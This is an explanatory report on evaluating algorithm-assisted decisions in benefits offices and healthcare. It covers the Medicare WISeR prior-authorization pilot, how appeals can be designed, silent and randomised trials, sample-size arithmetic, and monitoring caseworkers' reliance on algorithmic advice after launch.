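The contractor in Ohio, Innovaccer, shows how a default can limit such damage. EFF's records show that the company warned about a month before the launch that its software was not ready. Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until it had a full system. That would let some wasteful treatment through, but it would prevent a software delay from becoming a refusal. Even so, doctors in Ohio later complained of long waits that left patients in pain.

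The records also show that two contractors denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the contractor in Washington, denied more than it approved. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The figures appear in a critical report from Senator Cantwell's office, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Hanson notes that the CMS letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

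HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises the first independent study, in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured how much care patients received. They compared the change in the six states with the change elsewhere, using the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other WISeR services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services which did not yet need approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the drop.

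The drop may be partly temporary. According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, which relays the University of Minnesota's summary, injections were down about 21% in the first three months and 9% in the next three. The decline in the other services shrank less, from 21% to 18%.

Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, because both were introduced together. Appeals won't settle whether the care was necessary, since some doctors may have stopped offering the procedures instead of requesting approval, and their patients would have no denial to appeal.

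### Four choices in designing appeals

| Choice | Option that protects claimants more | Its cost |
|---|---|---|
| When review happens | Before the decision takes effect | More reviews, and payments to some ineligible people |
| Who has to prove the case | The agency | Some real overpayments go unrecovered because records are missing |
| What the appeal reader sees | The evidence, without the algorithm's score | The reader may miss a pattern that the algorithm detected |
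| What follows a successful appeal | A check of similar cases | Wasted work if the mistake was a one-off |

Review before the decision takes effect matters most when a delay causes harm that a later payment can't undo, as with rent or food. For a small refund, a quick appeal afterwards may be enough. An office that can't review every refusal can still keep paying existing recipients until it has heard their appeals.

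The burden of proof should depend partly on who can get the evidence. A new claimant usually has to show some proof of income, and asking for last month's payslip is reasonable. Demanding one from seven years ago is much less reasonable, especially when the agency chose to reopen the case and has the power to ask the employer for it.

The algorithm's score may sway even an appeal reader who has already judged the case, as it swayed people in the experiment by Agudo and colleagues. The office should therefore never show the appeal reader the score. Both the reader and the claimant still need the specific reason for the refusal, such as a rent figure that doesn't match the lease. The claimant can't respond if the reader relies on a fact the claimant has never seen.

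Checking similar cases after a successful appeal can make up for a low appeal rate. Suppose 30 of the office's 64 wrongful refusals happened because the algorithm misreads payslips from people with irregular hours. At the rates used earlier, each of these 30 people has an 8% chance of appealing and winning, so appeals alone would correct two or three of the refusals. But the chance that at least one person wins is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%.

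If that first successful appeal leads caseworkers to recheck all 80 refusals of the same type, at their usual error rate they will correct about 27 of the 30 wrong ones and wrongly approve about 10 of the other 50. At $40 per refusal, the check costs $3,200, or about $120 per correction. To avoid a full recheck every time an appeal succeeds by chance, the office could recheck ten similar refusals first and continue only if it finds more mistakes.

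This works only if someone records why each appeal succeeded and compares the reasons. Medicare Advantage insurers report denials and appeals to the government only as totals for each contract, so outsiders can't see whether the overturned denials cluster around one treatment. KFF reports that CMS is testing reporting by plan and type of service in 2026 and expects to require it of all plans in 2027.

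## Testing a decision structure in use

An office can find faults in its algorithm through successful appeals. But to learn whether a different decision structure would work better, it has to run different structures on similar claims and compare the results.

Testing the algorithm by itself is not enough. In the earlier tables, an algorithm that makes 94 errors per 1,000 claims led to between 37 and 144 errors, depending on how the office combined its answers with the caseworkers'. A trial that compares caseworkers with and without the algorithm is more useful, but it tests only one way of using it. In such a trial, the invented benefits office would record about 100 errors with advice and 120 without. It might then adopt the advice and never learn that the same process would lead to 71 errors when the algorithm decides the clear claims and caseworkers decide the rest.

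Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a trial may also mislead, finding no benefit from useful help because the tool delivers it badly.

Each arm of a trial should be a complete decision structure. The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, compared standard reading by two radiologists with an arrangement in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers and colleagues could then conclude that screening programmes might consider adopting that arrangement. A test of the software alone would not have justified this conclusion.

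### Starting with a silent trial

In a silent trial, the algorithm runs on new cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. This tests the algorithm on current cases without putting anyone at risk. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials as preparation for randomised ones, which cost much more.

*The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for detecting a kidney obstruction in infants. The researchers measured how often it scored an infant with the condition above one without it. That figure fell from 90% in earlier testing to 50% in the silent trial, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two separate silent trials.

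Hospitals can also use a silent trial to decide how to set up an algorithm. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes one such trial in Britain's National Health Service. Clinicians could not see the AI's output, so it could not influence their decisions or delay care. The evaluators reviewed the output afterwards and used their findings to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents.

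If the benefits office also audits the claims in a silent trial, it can calculate the errors it would make under each way of splitting claims or combining judgments. This can narrow the choice to two or three structures, but the office can learn how caseworkers respond to advice or to handling mostly unclear claims only from a live trial.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on medical AI in use, notes that healthcare has no formal guidance for silent trials and that researchers run them in different ways. An office should at least decide in advance how long its trial will last and what result would end the project.

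### Randomising claims, caseworkers or offices

| What the office randomises | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Seeing the algorithm on one claim doesn't change how a caseworker handles the next | Caseworkers may carry habits from one structure to the other |
| Caseworkers | Caseworkers work separately, and there are plenty of them | A few unusually good or careless people can tip the result |
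| Offices | Colleagues influence one another, or compete for the same limited appointments | Few agencies have enough offices |

Randomising claims usually needs the smallest sample, because every caseworker works under every structure and differences between caseworkers largely cancel out. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question whether the results of such a trial would hold under full adoption. The judge in the Dane County trial saw the algorithm's recommendation in only half of the cases. A judge in that position may ignore the recommendation to treat all defendants consistently, but might come to rely on it if it appeared every time.

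Suppose a trial provides algorithmic advice on half of all claims, and caseworkers who disagree with the advice follow it 30% of the time. If every claim came with advice, they would follow it 40% of the time. If caseworkers and the algorithm disagree on 190 of every 1,000 claims, advice changes 57 decisions per 1,000 claims with advice in the trial and 76 under full adoption. The trial therefore underestimates the effect of full adoption on these decisions by a quarter.

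The trial can also overestimate the effect. If the algorithm recommends home visits and a caseworker has time for only five a week, the caseworker will follow a smaller share of the recommendations once every claim comes with advice. In Raji and Liu's model, this share also falls when people lose trust as they see more of the algorithm's mistakes, though that requires them to learn how cases turn out.

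Raji and Liu simulated these responses using the Dane County records, replacing the real judge with two or three imaginary ones. They did not measure any of the responses in real judges. Varying how often each imaginary judge saw the recommendation changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men.

The Dane County researchers looked for effects that spread from one case to the next and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test measured only whether the order of the cases mattered. It could not detect a judge's response to the overall share of cases with a recommendation, because that share never varied. They suggest varying the share between decision makers, for instance by giving some judges the recommendation in every case and others in none.

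### When people change with practice

Caseworkers may also take months to learn how to use an algorithm, and most trials can't show this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 and found that only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use. The typical participant made 28 decisions. Of all the trials, about 69% randomised decision makers, 19% randomised individual decisions and 4% randomised groups of decision makers. These figures are approximate because an AI tool did the search and one person corrected its many mistakes.

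They propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Some people use the algorithm throughout and others never use it, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. A six-month trial with monthly changes has 12 such patterns, so it needs at least 12 caseworkers, and many more for a reliable result. Invented results for the sixth month might look like this:

| Caseworkers | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
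| Have never used the algorithm | 120 |
| Are using it for the first time | 110 |
| Have used it since the start | 100 |
| Used it for five months and have just lost it | 128 |

Here the algorithm prevents 10 errors immediately and another 10 once caseworkers are used to it. Caseworkers who no longer have it make 8 more errors than those who never had it, which suggests they have lost some skill.

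If the algorithm adds errors at first but prevents them later, the office should let caseworkers practise before they use it on real claims. If the benefit fades, caseworkers may be accepting too much advice or ignoring too much. The office can't tell which from the error totals alone, so it would also have to look at what advice they accept, or interview them.

This design avoids a bias that can be large. Suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and regular use makes caseworkers 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. By Wang and Baiocchi's formula, a long trial that gives advice on a random half of claims would understate the benefit of full adoption by 4 percentage points, which is more than the difference in accuracy between the office's caseworkers and its algorithm.

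However, the double wedge's estimates vary more by chance. In their simulations of reliance growing by this amount, it needed at least about 830 decision makers to give a more accurate estimate than randomising decisions did, and the typical trial in their review had 89. A small agency that only wants to know the effect of full adoption would do better to have some caseworkers always use the new structure and others never use it.

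### Ways round selective labels

The people running a trial also need to find out which decisions were wrong, even when a decision prevents them from observing the outcome that would show this. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise which cases come with advice | Whether advice changes the number of errors, but not the total | Advice affects people only by changing the decision about them, and advice on one case doesn't influence the next |
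| Compare lenient and strict decision makers who receive cases almost at random | How some of the people whom strict ones refuse or detain would have turned out | Both receive similar cases and affect the outcome only through the decision under study |
| Audit a random sample of all decisions | The total of each kind of error | An auditor can still establish the right answer |

In their study of bail decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that defendants did not know whether the judge had seen the algorithm's recommendation. If a judge told a defendant about it, the defendant might behave differently even though the decision was the same.

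Comparing judges fails if the lenient ones also do something else that affects outcomes, such as requiring treatment more often. The people they release might then behave better than they would have under another judge's conditions.

Audits are the best choice for the benefits office because an auditor can check whether a refused claimant qualified. The auditor should not see the decision or the algorithm's answer, since either could sway their judgment. Auditors also make mistakes. If they misjudge 3% of claims at random, true error rates of 12.0% and 9.4% appear as about 14.3% and 11.8%, and the office must audit about a third more claims to tell them apart.

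In breast screening, the MASAI researchers had to wait for missed cancers to be found, so they first published interim safety results, as The ASCO Post reports. An agency that must wait years for its main result should likewise plan an earlier check for harm.

### How many claims the office needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of claims needed in each arm:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

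A trial comparing two error rates needs about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² claims in each arm, where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference between them. With this many claims, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d* at the 5% significance level. To tell the caseworkers' 12.0% error rate from the algorithm's 9.4%, the office needs 16 × 0.107 × 0.893 / 0.026², or about 2,260 claims in each arm.

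| Comparison | Error rates | Claims in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone and the split between clear and unclear claims | 12.0% and 7.1% | 580 |
| Caseworkers alone and algorithm alone | 12.0% and 9.4% | 2,260 |
| Caseworkers alone and caseworkers with advice | 12.0% and 10.0% | 3,920 |
| Two fairly good structures | 8% and 7% | 11,100 |
| Caseworkers with advice and algorithm alone | 10.0% and 9.4% | 38,900 |

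An office with 1,000 claims a year would need four and a half years to compare its caseworkers with its algorithm. A small agency should therefore test structures that it expects to differ widely, or run a joint trial with other agencies. If it runs a small trial anyway and finds no significant difference, it can't conclude that the structures are equally good.

When neither the caseworker nor the algorithm sees the other's answer, the office can have both decide the same claims. Comparing them this way takes about 2,200 audited claims in total if their errors are independent, and fewer if their errors overlap. Giving each a separate set of claims would take about 4,500.

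The office needs more claims to measure each kind of error separately. It needs about 4,100 claims in each arm to distinguish the caseworkers' 10% rate of wrongful refusals from the algorithm's 8%. To distinguish a 20% rate of wrongful grants from a 15% rate, it needs about 4,600 in each arm, because only one claim in five is ineligible and so could be wrongly granted.

A trial needs even more claims to compare groups of claimants. If disabled claimants make 10% of claims, the office needs 22,600 claims in each arm to detect a fall from 12.0% to 9.4% in that group. To detect that a new structure helps one group 2.6 points more than another, it needs about 9,000 claims in each arm, even if the groups are the same size. Most offices won't have that many, so a trial that finds no difference between groups may have been too small to detect one.

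If the office randomises caseworkers instead of claims, it has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims per caseworker and *r* is the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between caseworkers. With 100 claims per caseworker and an *r* of just 1%, the sample needed in each arm rises from 2,260 claims to about 4,500, or 45 caseworkers. A longer trial would let each caseworker handle more claims, so the office would need fewer caseworkers, but it would still need at least 23 in each arm.

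### When a decision counts as wrong

An audit can show that a structure produces fewer errors without showing that any caseworker decided badly. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of someone who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that stays dry. To judge the choice, a researcher has to ask whether it was the best one given the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet or to carry an umbrella.

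If wrongly paying a claim is as bad as wrongly refusing one, a caseworker with 100 claims that are each 70% likely to be eligible is right to pay them all, even though an audit will find about 30 wrongful grants.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can blame people's poor results on bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer. Participants need to know how their choices will be scored and how the evidence they see relates to the truth. Of 39 studies that reported flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard in even one condition. The flaws reported in the other 29 may be real, but some participants may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

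This criticism applies to explanations of why people err, and an office doesn't need such an explanation to choose the structure with the lowest harm score. The criticism matters when a manager wants to discipline or retrain a caseworker. Before doing either, the office should tell caseworkers how much worse one kind of error is than the other and how accurate the algorithm is on each type of claim.

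### What to monitor after the trial

Results can change after a trial ends, as they did in Kentucky, where the rise in lenient bail faded within a few years. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) treats reviewers' edits, overrides and acceptances as evidence that a hospital can collect during ordinary work. A benefits office can collect the same kind of evidence, but most of it has more than one possible meaning.

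| What to track | What a change can mean |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, for each group | If one rises while the other falls, a cut-off may have moved or staff may have become stricter. A rise in one group may mean that the algorithm misreads its claims. |
| Agreement with planted errors | A rise suggests that caseworkers have stopped checking, unless the planted errors have become harder to spot. |
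| Time per claim | A fall can come from practice, easier claims or skipped checks. |
| Disagreement with the algorithm | A fall may mean that the algorithm has improved or that caseworkers have given up challenging it. A sudden rise may mean a software fault. |
| Appeals | Fewer appeals may mean better decisions, or letters that never arrived. More may mean clearer letters. |
| Each measure by month | A slow drift suggests changing habits or claims. A jump suggests a software update or a new law. |

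Planted errors help the office interpret its other measures. The office can plant one by taking a claim that an auditor has already settled, reversing the algorithm's correct recommendation and putting the claim back in the queue. This harms no claimant, because the real decision has already gone out. If time per claim halves and caseworkers still reject 80% of planted errors, they have probably just become faster, but if they reject only 60%, they are probably skipping checks. The office would need about 84 planted errors in each period to detect such a fall reliably. The errors should resemble the algorithm's real mistakes, since absurd ones are too easy to catch.

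To tell whether the claims have changed or the new structure is working less well, the office can keep a small random share of claims under the old structure. If errors rise under both structures, the claims have probably become harder. If they rise only under the new one, its advantage is shrinking. An agency with 12,000 claims a year could keep 5% (600) under the old structure and audit those along with 600 of the others. That is enough to check each year for a gap as large as that between 12.0% and 7.1%.

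*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or withdraw medical AI in routine practice. Before launch, the office should decide what result would make it return to the old structure and who can order the switch back. It also has to keep enough trained caseworkers to carry out that switch.
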